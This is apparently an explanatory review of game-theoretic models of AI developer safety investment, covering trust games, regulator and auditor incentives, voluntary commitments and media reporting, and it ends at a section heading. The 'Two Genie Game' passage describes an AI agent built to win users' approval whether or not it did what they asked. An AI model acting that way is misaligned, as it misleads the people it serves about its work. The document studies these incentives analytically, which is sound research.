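# Developer safety investment as a cooperation problem

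## The choice between safe and unsafe development as a game

An AI developer has to decide how much to spend on making its system safe. The money goes on testing, better data, and research into how the system might fail or how people might misuse it. A developer that holds a product back until it passes its tests may also lose customers to a faster firm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that higher sales and fewer lawsuits may not repay this spending. Much of the benefit goes to users of the product, rival developers, and people who bought nothing. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, or social dilemma, in which all would do better if all contributed, but each expects to do better still by holding back.

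Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each actor's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of the actors, their options, and a payoff for each actor under every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. In the games below, a developer can either cooperate by paying the extra cost of safe development or defect by developing unsafely to avoid that cost. This simplifies the choice, since real developers can spend a little or a lot on safety, as Askell and colleagues concede, and some may cut corners without meaning to.

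### One developer and one user

In the simplest game, a user decides whether to adopt a product and a developer decides whether to build it safely. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this game as the basis for a model of media coverage, with the following payoffs (the user's comes first in each cell).

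| | Safe development | Unsafe development |
|---|---|---|
| User adopts | 0.4, 0.3 | −0.8, 0.4 |
| User refuses | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

All eight payoffs come from four quantities. The developer gains b = 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, safe or unsafe. Safe development costs the developer c = 0.1 more than unsafe development, which has zero cost in the model. A user who adopts gains B = 0.4 from a safe product and loses L = 0.8 from an unsafe one. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between payoffs are meaningful.

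If the user adopts, the developer's payoff is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for safe development and 0.4 for unsafe development. If the user refuses, the payoff is −0.1 for safe development and 0 for unsafe development. In both cases, unsafe development has the higher payoff by 0.1, the safety cost, so the developer does not need to predict what the user will do.

The user has to guess whether the product is safe. If y is the probability that it is, adopting yields yB − (1 − y)L on average, or 1.2y − 0.8 with these numbers. Adopting is better than refusing only when y is above L/(B + L), which is two thirds. A user who has worked through the developer's payoffs sets y to zero and refuses. The only equilibrium is therefore refusal and unsafe development, which gives both sides zero when the user could have had 0.4 and the developer 0.3. This loss is large relative to the 0.1 the developer would have to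 spend on safety, which would raise an adopting user's payoff by 1.2, from −0.8 to 0.4.

Only the developer is tempted to exploit the other player. A user who meets a safe developer does best by adopting, which is also what the developer wants, but a developer who meets a trusting user does best by cutting corners. Economists have long studied this structure in trade between strangers as the trust game, which Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, describe as effectively a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. In *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (2011), a buyer pays for an item and the seller then decides whether to ship it. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), the seller decides on quality after the buyer has chosen to trust, and if the two meet only once, the buyer stays away and the seller earns zero. Those sellers bear the cost of honesty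 only once they have a customer, while an AI developer pays for safety before it knows whether anyone will adopt, which is the reason for the −0.1 in the table.

This result depends on the user not knowing how the developer built the product. If the user knew, they would adopt a safe product, giving the developer a payoff of 0.3, and refuse an unsafe one, giving it 0. A purely selfish developer would therefore build safely, as it would whenever b is larger than c. A penalty can also make safe development the better choice. If an unsafe developer with a customer always has to pay F, its payoff drops from b to b − F, which is less than the b − c from safe development whenever F is larger than c.

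Besides refusal, the game has another bad outcome, in which unsafe products are widely used. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) expresses the value of an unsafe product as a fraction of the value of a safe one, and the fraction can be positive or negative. Bashir and colleagues do the same. The fraction may be positive for a chatbot that sometimes leaks conversations, if it still saves its users more trouble than it causes. When the fraction is positive, users adopt the product whether or not it is safe, so the developer saves c by making it unsafe.

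The papers write these quantities in different ways:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| b | adoption gain: what the developer earns when a user adopts | b_P, b_c |
| c | safety cost: the extra cost of safe development | c_P, c_c, c |
| B | user benefit from adopting a safe product | b_U, b_u |
| L | user loss from adopting an unsafe product | c_u, or a negative fraction of B |
| F | penalty on an unsafe developer | u, v |

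### Two rival developers

A developer also watches other developers. Two well-known games describe how they may interact, and each requires a different remedy. The payoffs in the next two tables are illustrative, not estimates, and the row developer's payoff is listed first.

Illustration: a prisoner's dilemma

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Unsafe | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

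A developer that cuts corners gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival develops safely, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners and get 2, though each would get 3 if both developed safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines the prisoner's dilemma by this ranking of payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

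Illustration: an assurance game

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Unsafe | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only one payoff has changed. A developer that undercuts a safe rival now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers leave or a court awards damages. Safety is now the better choice against a safe rival (3 versus 2) but still the worse one against an unsafe rival (1 versus 2). The game, also called the stag hunt, has two equilibria: both developers are safe, or both are unsafe. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will be safe with probability p, safe development has an average payoff of 3p + (1 − p) and unsafe development has a payoff of 2. Safety is therefore the better choice when p is above one half.

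In an assurance game, an inspection that convinces each developer that the other is behaving safely is enough to secure cooperation. The same inspection achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knows its rival is safe still earns more by cutting corners, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues make the more general point that every adjustment that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the adjustments that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

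It is unclear which table fits AI development better. The answer depends on how much a developer gains by being unsafe while its rival is safe. In models of a development race, such as the one in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), safe development is slower as well as more expensive, which increases that gain. Askell and colleagues leave open whether the problem exists and how severe it is, since the first firm into a market does not always keep an advantage. They add that some dilemmas between firms are good for everyone else. For example, customers benefit from a price war that hurts the firms, and antitrust law exists to keep firms from escaping it. Developers who agreed to maintain safety could still compete on everything else.

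### Who gains from safety, and who can check it

Users are the beneficiaries in the first game, and they can put pressure on developers by refusing a product, paying less for it, or damaging the developer's reputation after an accident. All of this requires information that most users lack. Askell and colleagues observe that airline passengers cannot judge aviation software, and users of complex machine learning systems are in much the same position. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor substitute for that information when a failure may be irreversible.

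Rival developers also benefit from a developer's safety investment, though less obviously, because users who cannot tell products apart have to judge them by the average. Suppose there are 100 developers, the payoffs are those above, and users adopt only when more than two thirds of products are safe. With 66 safe developers, users avoid all 100, but with 67 they adopt, and the 33 unsafe developers receive the same 0.4 as the others without having paid the 0.1. A developer that knew it would be the 67th would pay, but hardly any developer could know that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries in a similar position, noting that each gains when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep its own development advantages.

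Rivals are well placed to check whether a developer is working safely, because they know which corners it might cut. The American nuclear industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also spreads good practice among plants. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. If so, peer inspection may work best when a regulator backs it, and its success in the nuclear industry is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it first appears.

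A product can harm third parties, who cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy it. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the danger extended to pedestrians and other drivers. When a court buys software to predict reoffending, defendants suffer from its errors. Third parties depend instead on liability law, which lets them sue after the harm, and on regulators, who can act before it. Both protections have gaps. Harm such as a general loss of trust in online information is hard to attribute to one firm, a disaster may cost more than any firm or insurer can pay, and future generations can neither sue nor vote.

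Harm to third parties also weakens the pressure from users. The more of the damage that falls on bystanders, the smaller the user's own loss L, and the smaller the share of products that must be safe before users are willing to adopt. When L is 0.1 instead of 0.8, that share falls from two thirds to one fifth. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues restrict their model to harm that reaches the immediate user and say that wider social harm would need a substantially different model. However, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and their immediate users. To that extent, a developer has a selfish reason to take care, but still none to consider the harm that falls on everyone else.

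### How strategies spread by copying

So far we have assumed that the user works out the developer's payoffs and acts on the result, but few users do this. Evolutionary game theory replaces this calculation with copying. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, and social scientists adopted it to study how habits and norms spread. In the version that Alalawi and colleagues use, users copy other users who are doing better, and developers do the same with other developers, so nobody needs complete information or perfect rationality. "Evolution" here means only that strategies become more or less common.

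For very large populations the standard tool is an equation called the replicator dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. In the form that the AI papers use, it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less declines. The factor xᵢ is there because actors can copy only what they see others doing. Where there are just two strategies, as with safe and unsafe development, the equation simplifies. If y is now the share of developers who build safely, then

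dy/dt = y(1 − y)[f(safe) − f(unsafe)]

In the game between users and developers, let x be the share of users who adopt. A safe developer earns xb − c on average and an unsafe one earns xb, so the bracket equals −c however many users adopt. The same reasoning for users gives a second equation, and with the numbers from the first table the pair is

dy/dt = −0.1y(1 − y)

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.2y − 0.8)

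Suppose nine developers in ten are safe at the start. Adoption grows because the safe share is above two thirds. Meanwhile, unsafe developers earn 0.1 more than safe ones, so others imitate them. When the safe share drops below two thirds, users begin to abandon the product, and the two populations move towards the equilibrium already calculated, in which users refuse the product and developers are unsafe. Because adoption and corner-cutting rise together at first, growing use of a product does not prove that its developers are careful.

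Real populations are small, and accidents matter in them. Models of finite populations therefore make copying a matter of chance. An actor A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen actor B from the same population and copies B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The strength of selection, β, sets how closely actors follow payoffs. At β = 0, an actor copies another half the time regardless of payoffs, and at very high β it nearly always ends up with the higher-payoff strategy. With β = 1 and a payoff 0.1 higher for unsafe development, a safe developer copies an unsafe one 52.5 percent of the time, and an unsafe developer copies a safe one 47.5 percent of the time. Actors also explore, occasionally switching to another strategy at random. Without exploration, a population in which everyone used the same strategy would never change.

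Small differences add up in a population of 50 developers with β = 1 and exploration so rare that one experiment runs its course before the next begins. A single unsafe developer among 49 safe ones has about a 9.6 percent chance of being copied until all 50 are unsafe. A single safe developer among 49 unsafe ones has about a 0.07 percent chance of converting the rest. So over a long period, the population will spend more than 99 percent of its time with every developer unsafe. Modellers call the share of time spent in each state the stationary distribution, and it is often their main result for finite populations.

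The long-run shares of compliers and defectors can differ from what short-run changes suggest. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled 100 AI researchers who meet in groups of up to 20 and choose whether to make a sacrifice to follow a safety norm. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in it risks a loss. Under some conditions, a mixture of compliers and defectors was stable against small disturbances, but the population still spent most of its time with nearly everyone defecting.

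### What the models can show

Models of this kind can show which conditions favour safety and which changes would make no difference. In the basic game, the gap between safe and unsafe development is c, and it does not depend on b, B or L. Making a product twice as profitable or twice as useful would therefore not change the developer's choice. Reducing the extra cost of building safely would slow the decline but not reverse it, unless that cost fell to zero. Only something that makes a developer's earnings depend on its own safety can do more. LaCroix and Mohseni reach conclusions of the same type for their norm. Compliance becomes more attractive as its cost falls, as groups get smaller, and as people think failure more likely and more harmful. These results hold for all values the model allows.

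The 99 percent figure depends heavily on the number of developers and on β. With 5 developers instead of 50, which is closer to the number at the frontier of AI, the same formula gives about 60 percent. If β is then raised from 1 to 10, it gives 98 percent. None of these papers estimates β from the behaviour of real firms, so their percentages are not predictions about the AI industry. The modellers mostly accept this. LaCroix and Mohseni look for qualitative results and offer "tentative hypotheses" to combine with evidence. Alalawi and colleagues treat their model as a tool for thinking through the assumptions behind a policy, and say that its predictions still need testing.

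Some of the simplifications could change even the qualitative results. Han and colleagues object that existing models concentrate on races in which the winner takes nearly everything, although open and proprietary AI models coexist and serve different customers. The basic game also matches users with developers at random. Alalawi and colleagues want future models to let users choose among AI systems and let developers move to places with lighter rules. These two changes might well have opposite effects on safety, because users who could recognise a safe developer would choose it, while a developer that could relocate would be harder to penalise.

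## Regulators and auditors who penalise unsafe developers

In the basic game, a penalty larger than the safety cost c makes safe development the better choice. If every unsafe developer faces the penalty, safe developers no longer have to fear that unsafe rivals will undercut them. Users do not have to judge products themselves, and the penalty can also cover harm to bystanders. Alalawi and colleagues cite existing government regulation of cars and medical devices as a precedent in favour of regulating AI.

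Encouragement without penalties may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an industry stuck in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game because its customers cannot compare firms. A data protection law that makes neglecting data protection cost more than complying removes that equilibrium. If firms imitate successful peers, compliance spreads on its own once it passes a tipping point, so the regulator can begin with the most visible firms.

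Penalising unsafe developers depends on someone catching them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore included regulators in their model and gave them the same incentive to save money that developers have.

### When a penalty makes safety pay

The model adds a population of regulators to the users and developers of the basic game. Each encounter involves one randomly chosen member of each population. The regulator, which can be a public agency or a private audit firm acting for the government, either enforces safety rules or cuts corners. Enforcement means writing the rules and developing tools to detect unsafe work. Regulators copy their more successful peers, as users and developers do.

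An unsafe developer pays the penalty F only if a user has adopted its product and the regulator is effective. Let x be the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who are effective. The average payoffs are then

safe developer: xb − c

unsafe developer: xb − xzF

The adoption gain b cancels out, and safe development pays better when

F × x × z > c

Alalawi and colleagues set F at 1.5 and c at 0.5, so the product of x (the share of users who adopt) and z (the share of regulators who are effective) must exceed one third. If every user adopts, more than a third of regulators must be effective. If only half of users adopt, more than two thirds must be, and if a third or fewer adopt, even perfect enforcement fails. User adoption matters because they assume that regulators penalise an unsafe product only after someone adopts it. If regulators could punish developers before release,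 the condition would be only Fz > c.

If the penalty F in the formula were 15 instead of 1.5, one effective regulator in thirty would be enough when all users adopt, so a government short of inspectors could apparently compensate with larger fines. But a penalty smaller than c achieves nothing, however many inspectors there are. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models drug companies, warns that AI firms may come to treat fines as an ordinary overhead if safety testing becomes too burdensome. It suggests also rewarding compliance, for example with vouchers for faster official product review. In the same model, restoring compliance in an industry that has nearly abandoned it takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have, because recovery from such a low level is slow.

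### Why regulators cut corners as well

So far we have taken z as given. To derive it, we need the regulator's payoffs. A regulator receives funding A whenever a user adopts a product. Effective regulation costs K, and punishing an offender costs a further P. (The paper writes A, K and P as b_R, c_R and v.) When the user adopts, the regulator earns the following.

| | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
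|---|---|---|
| Effective regulator | A − K | A − K − P |
| Lax regulator | A | A |

When the user refuses, an effective regulator loses K and a lax one earns zero. The lax regulator is better off in every case. If y is the share of safe developers, its average advantage is

K + x(1 − y)P

With K and P both at 0.5, a regulator's advantage from cutting corners lies between 0.5 and 1. The penalty F does not affect this advantage, because it hurts the developer without bringing the regulator any income. Regulators would therefore still gain by cutting corners however much a government raised F. As regulators copy one another, z falls towards zero, and the expected penalty xzF falls with it.

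The populations then end up in one of the two bad outcomes of the game without regulators, in which developers build unsafe products and users either all adopt them or all refuse them. Heavy penalties therefore do not prevent these outcomes if regulators have no reason to enforce them.

This conclusion assumes that regulators care only about money and that nobody can tell a good regulator from a bad one. Public officials may have other motives. The assumptions are more plausible for private audit firms, which have profits to protect, and Alalawi and colleagues have in mind delegating regulation to such firms. K is also likely to be high for advanced AI, because evaluating a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and scarce expertise, and public bodies have to compete with developers for both.

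### Rewards for catching offenders

One remedy is for the government to pay the regulator a reward R for each unsafe developer that it catches. Effective regulation then pays when

x(1 − y)(R − P) > K

Alalawi and colleagues try a net reward, R − P, of 1.5 with K at 0.5. If all users adopt, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. The reward depends on there being unsafe developers to penalise, so successful enforcement weakens the incentive to keep enforcing.

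The result is a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators earn rewards by enforcing the rules, so developers start building safely. Rewards then become scarce, regulators stop enforcing, and developers return to building unsafely. If all users keep adopting, the equations imply that over a full cycle the effective share of regulators averages c/F and the unsafe share of developers averages K/(R − P). With the numbers above, both are one third.

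Doubling F to 3 halves the average share of effective regulators, from one third to one sixth, but does not change the average share of unsafe developers. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for a game in which one AI model audits the work of another, and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties" known from earlier work on inspections. A larger reward or cheaper regulation does reduce unsafe development, but neither is an easy solution. To bring the unsafe share down to 1 percent, the net reward would have to be 50, a hundred times the cost of regulating.

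Whether users adopt depends on how an unsafe product affects them. Alalawi and colleagues started the model with either a tenth or half of each population cooperating, meaning that users trust, developers act safely and regulators are effective.

| Value of an unsafe product to its user | A tenth cooperate at the start | Half cooperate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a safe product's value | Safety and enforcement spread, then enforcement lapses | Cycle |
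| A loss half as large as the gain from a safe product | Users refuse; no safety or enforcement | Cycle |
| A loss as large as the gain from a safe product | Users refuse; no safety or enforcement | Users refuse; no safety or enforcement |

Alalawi and colleagues also simulated finite populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. When regulation cost little and unsafe products still had some value, small rewards left developers unsafe and regulators lax, while larger rewards produced a mixture of safe and unsafe periods. When unsafe products were harmful, users never adopted products, whatever the reward, so rewards are least useful for the most dangerous products, where regulation matters most.

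### Users who trust only effective regulators

The other remedy gives regulators a reputation. Users follow a policy of conditional trust, adopting a product only if the regulator responsible for it has a good record. A lax regulator then gets no adoption and so no funding. Let x now stand for the share of users with this policy, the rest refusing every product. Effective regulation pays when

xA + x(1 − y)(R − P) > K

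The second term is the old reward, which vanishes as offenders disappear, while the first term remains. When every developer is safe, the condition is xA > K, so the funding that adoption brings must exceed the cost of regulating. With A at 4 and K at 0.5, regulators keep working if more than an eighth of users trust conditionally. If every user does, the condition becomes A > K. The state in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators are effective is then stable, provided that F is also larger than c.

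In the finite-population simulations with cheap regulation, conditional trust solved the problem at every level of reward, including when unsafe products were harmful. Conditional trust can get started among lax regulators because a conditional truster who meets only lax regulators never adopts anything, and so earns zero, the same as a user who refuses everything. Copying therefore doesn't favour refusers over conditional trusters, whose share can rise by chance. When there is no reward and every developer is unsafe, regulators gain by enforcing the rules once about one user in seven trusts conditionally.

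The outcome changed when Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of regulation, K, to 5, above the funding of 4. Even if all users trust conditionally, the funding then doesn't cover enforcement when developers are safe, so regulators again need rewards collected from offenders. When unsafe products had some value, a sufficiently large reward produced the familiar cycle, but conditional trust led users to stop adopting some that would still have done them good. When unsafe products were harmful, trust, safety and regulation never appeared.

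Alalawi and colleagues keep both remedies in the version published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in January 2026, with the same proviso about the cost of regulation. They want governments to build their own capacity to test AI systems and to subsidise promising evaluators, which would lower K or help to cover it. They also propose a register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system, and suggest that evaluators announce planned tests in advance.

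Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators are effective, and the model assumes that this is public. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) examines media reports as a way to encourage effective regulation. The remedy also requires the regulator's income to depend on adoption. This is true of an audit firm that lives on fees, but not of an agency that receives the same budget from the treasury every year. A bad reputation would do such an agency little harm unless politicians took notice.

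### Paying auditors for deterrence

Governments can also try to create the link themselves by changing how they pay auditors. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies a market of 50 private auditors and 50 AI developers in which the government cannot tell in advance which auditors are good.

1. The government requires every developer to use a licensed auditor.
2. Each auditor chooses its quality. A high-quality auditor invests in tools and staff, catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, and makes a loss of 1 before any public payment. A low-quality auditor catches nobody and breaks even.
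3. Developers see what their auditor has chosen and then decide whether to build safely. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some are safe only under a high-quality auditor.
4. If an auditor catches an unsafe developer, that developer has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one, which reduces its chance of reaching the market first.
5. The government pays the auditor according to a rule that it has announced.

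A flat payment to all auditors would change nothing, since a low-quality auditor would still earn 1 more than a high-quality one. The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe developer caught, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. Under their alternative, a vigilant incentive, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following.

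| Developers' policy | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row is decisive because it describes developers who adapt to the audit they expect. Under the bounty, a good auditor deters these developers, catches nobody and loses 1, so it would have done better to invest nothing. A bounty above 1.67 would attract good auditors to a market full of unsafe developers, but only until the developers noticed and began to act safely. Alalawi's reward has the same weakness, but it is more severe here because these developers can see how good the auditor is before they act. In the simulations, bounties had a negligible effect on safety. Spending more on them did not help,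 and adding them to vigilant incentives made those incentives less effective.

Under the vigilant incentive, a good auditor keeps its payment when the developers it examines are safe, and a bad auditor loses its payment when they are unsafe. The payment must exceed the difference in profit between good and bad auditors, which is 1 here. Like conditional trust, the scheme rewards auditors when there is no unsafe development, so they don't lose income by preventing it.

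Paying auditors does not work perfectly. The top row of the table shows that if developers are safe out of habit, a low-quality auditor earns 1 more than a high-quality one. Auditors then become complacent, and unsafe development can return. In the simulations, many but not all auditors chose high quality where it was needed. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of developers from 50 to 10, the benefit of paying auditors weakened, which is discouraging because few firms work at the frontier of AI. The number of auditors made no difference.

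Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what the auditors missed, which is difficult. Bova and colleagues therefore describe private auditing and government monitoring as complements. The government may be able to detect minor failures as complaints and incident reports accumulate. For a catastrophic failure, it may learn that an auditor was bad only from the disaster the audit was supposed to prevent, and withdrawing a payment afterwards would do little to make up for the harm. Auditors might also stay out of a business in which one failure to detect unsafe work could ruin them.

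Some practical objections to bounties apply beyond government payments. An auditor that earns money only from offences has a reason to exaggerate or invent them, particularly when most developers are safe. A reputation system that rates auditors by how much wrongdoing they uncover would also act as a bounty if high ratings brought in future work. Users who practise conditional trust should therefore not judge a regulator by the number of developers it has punished. A regulator that punishes nobody may be useless, or it may be so effective that nobody dares to offend.

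Software companies already pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, apparently with good results. Bova and colleagues argue that these schemes succeed because the company itself offers the reward and is not punished for what the researcher finds, so their interests do not conflict. If a regulator fined companies based on these reports, the scheme would start to resemble the bounties that fail in the model.

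### When penalties stop useful development

Penalties can also slow development too much. Safety checks take time, and if a technology carries little danger, people may be better off getting it sooner. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examine this possibility by modelling a race between two developers for a large prize, such as dominance of a new market. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner has probability q of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

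Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability q. Together they do better than two safe developers if s(1 − q) is greater than 1. Each developer's own incentive to be unsafe is three times as strong, because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it, on average, against another unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Copying therefore leads to safety only if 3s(1 − q) is less than 1. When s is 1.5, two unsafe developers do better together if q is below 1/3, and copying leads to safety only if q is above 7/9. Between those values, two safe developers would do better together, but copying does not lead to safety.

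| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers together | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

A regulator is needed only in the middle range of risk. If it punishes all unsafe development, it also slows down developers in the lowest range, where speed is worth the risk. In the simulations, this happened whenever punishment took few resources to impose and had severe effects. The regulator can't easily confine itself to the middle range, because the risks of a new technology are hard to estimate until people use it widely, and by then it may be too late to change course.

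Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to be subject to punishment. Before the race, two developers can sign an agreement to build safely. If either refuses, neither can be punished. If both sign and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheat by slowing it down. When disaster was unlikely, developers who refused to sign and took risks dominated. At intermediate risk, those who signed, built safely and punished cheats dominated. At high risk, developers built safely without an agreement. In the model, each of these outcomes counts as the best for its level of risk, but when punishment was weak, some developers signed and then cheated.

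The agreement succeeds at intermediate risk because signatories build safely only with other signatories. Against a developer that refuses to sign, they build unsafely too, so the refuser has no slow and careful rival to exploit. This arrangement suits the developers better than everyone else, because it relies on the threat of a race between two unsafe developers.

The argument about over-regulation has a similar limitation. In this model, a technology with a 30 percent chance of disaster is worth rushing only because outcomes are judged by the developers' total payoff, and developers lose nothing beyond the prize in a disaster. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize, the same arithmetic would favour unsafe development only when the chance of disaster was below 3.3 percent, instead of 33 percent. Over-regulation is a serious concern for products whose failures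 mainly hurt their makers, but a much weaker one for systems that could cause widespread harm.

Bova and colleagues build on the same race and reach a compatible conclusion. Their example is a language model with a disaster risk of around 50 percent, for which skipping safety work makes development four times as fast. In the basic version of their model, auditing in this case mostly causes over-regulation. Auditing becomes significantly more beneficial when they add harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of society's benefit from getting the technology as soon as possible. It also becomes more beneficial if a disaster damages every developer, for instance through a public backlash against AI. When the harm to outsiders is large enough, they no longer regard over-regulation as an important concern and are willing to consider larger payments to auditors and penalties for negligent auditors.

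Bova and colleagues also compare auditors with a government that inspects developers directly and catches unsafe ones at the same rate. The government prevents more unsafe development, and eliminates it entirely in the middle range. But it keeps punishing developers in the low-risk range, whereas private auditors give up when they cannot deter unsafe development, because they stop earning the payment. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of auditors when the level of risk is uncertain, but it is one only if auditors give up where developers should be allowed to proceed. Auditors may also fail to deter a developer because the rewards of speed are enormous. In the model, that is a reason to let the developer proceed, but only because most of the losses are assumed to fall on developers.

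### Audits that measure the wrong harm

In all these models, an effective regulator knows what safe development is. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) drops this assumption. The paper takes the regulator and the audit as given, and considers a community that chooses between two AI agents. One agent tries to win its users' approval, whether or not it has done what they asked. The other audits each request for the harm it may cause, then grants, modifies or refuses it. Community members discuss their experiences and keep a shared record of the harm done.

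Once adoption of the audited agent passes a critical level, it almost always takes over, under certain conditions on how readily people respond to the experience of others. Lewis-Sandy proves that this does not, in general, prevent harm to the community. The audit weights four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), and its weights may differ from the community's. For example, an audit that counts deceit nine times as heavily as aggression will approve a change that reduces deceit by one unit and increases aggression by five. A community that cares equally about both would be four units worse off.

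The audit can also miss harm that appears only after the period it examines. Either mistake is hard to correct in this model, because a community does not switch back once the audited agent has become dominant. The result concerns the choice between AI agents, so it does not settle whether regulators will do their work. It does show that the remedies above also need a sound measure of safety. Conditional trust and vigilant incentives both reward regulators for performing well on some measure, and if that measure is wrong, regulators will enforce the wrong measure more diligently.

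## Users who check and media that inform them

Conditional trust made regulation work in the model of Alalawi and colleagues because every user already knew which regulators were effective. Real users have to learn this from someone, and if they can, they may also be able to learn directly which developers are safe. A developer that loses customers when users learn of its shortcuts has a reason to build safely even in a country with no AI regulator. Supporters of this view hope reputation can replace formal regulation, or at least keep regulators honest.

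Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three examples of publicity changing a technology company's conduct. In May 2024 Google began answering search queries with AI. The AI's advice to put glue on pizza spread from social media to the newspapers, and Google then improved the feature. Apple apologised and adopted an opt-in system after the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. After an investigation by Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that barred departing employees from disparaging the company. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite no figures for lost customers in these cases, so the companies may have acted out of embarrassment or to keep users from leaving.

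### How accurate reports make safety pay

The model adds two kinds of media to the basic game between a user and a developer. Good media investigate developers and correctly identify them as safe or unsafe with probability q. They charge for this because investigations cost money. Bad media don't investigate, charge nothing, and in effect toss a coin. A user can follow either kind, adopting only the products it calls safe. Users can also adopt everything, which amounts to blind trust, or refuse everything.

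Only the followers of good media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. A safe developer sells to such a user with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If m is the share of users who follow good media, a safe developer therefore earns m(2q − 1)b more from sales than an unsafe one, where b is the adoption gain. This has to exceed the safety cost c, so safety pays when

m > c / ((2q − 1)b)

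With q at 0.9, b at 0.4 and c at 0.1, the share is 31 percent. Fewer than a third of users can therefore keep developers safe for everyone, even if no regulator imposes fines.

The required share of users rises quickly as reports become less accurate. If good media are right 70 percent of the time instead of 90, 62.5 percent of users have to follow them. At 62.5 percent accuracy, developers only just recover the cost of safety even if all users follow good media. A higher safety cost also raises the required share. At 90 percent accuracy, safety is unprofitable once its cost, c, exceeds 0.32, even if all users follow good media. In the simulations, cooperation broke down somewhat earlier, at a c of about 0.25.

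### When a report is worth its price

Users buy reports only if they gain by it. Suppose a report costs 0.05 and, as in the basic game, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The user's average payoff then depends on the share of developers who make safe products.

| User's policy | 20% of developers safe | 60% safe | 95% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
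| Follow good media | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Follow bad media | −0.28 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Adopt everything | −0.56 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

Following good media is a user's best choice only when between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Below that range, refusing everything is better than paying to find the few safe developers, particularly as one report in ten is wrong. Above it, adopting everything is better, since a report costs money and sometimes warns against a good product. Bad media are never the best choice, because their reports are coin tosses, which always yield the average payoff of adopting and refusing.

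A higher price narrows the range in which users gain from reports. At a price of 0.1, they gain only when between 41 and 82 percent of developers are safe, and above 0.21 they never gain. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find a higher limit of about 0.35 in their simulations, which is hard to reconcile with these payoffs.

### Vigilance, blind trust and exploitation

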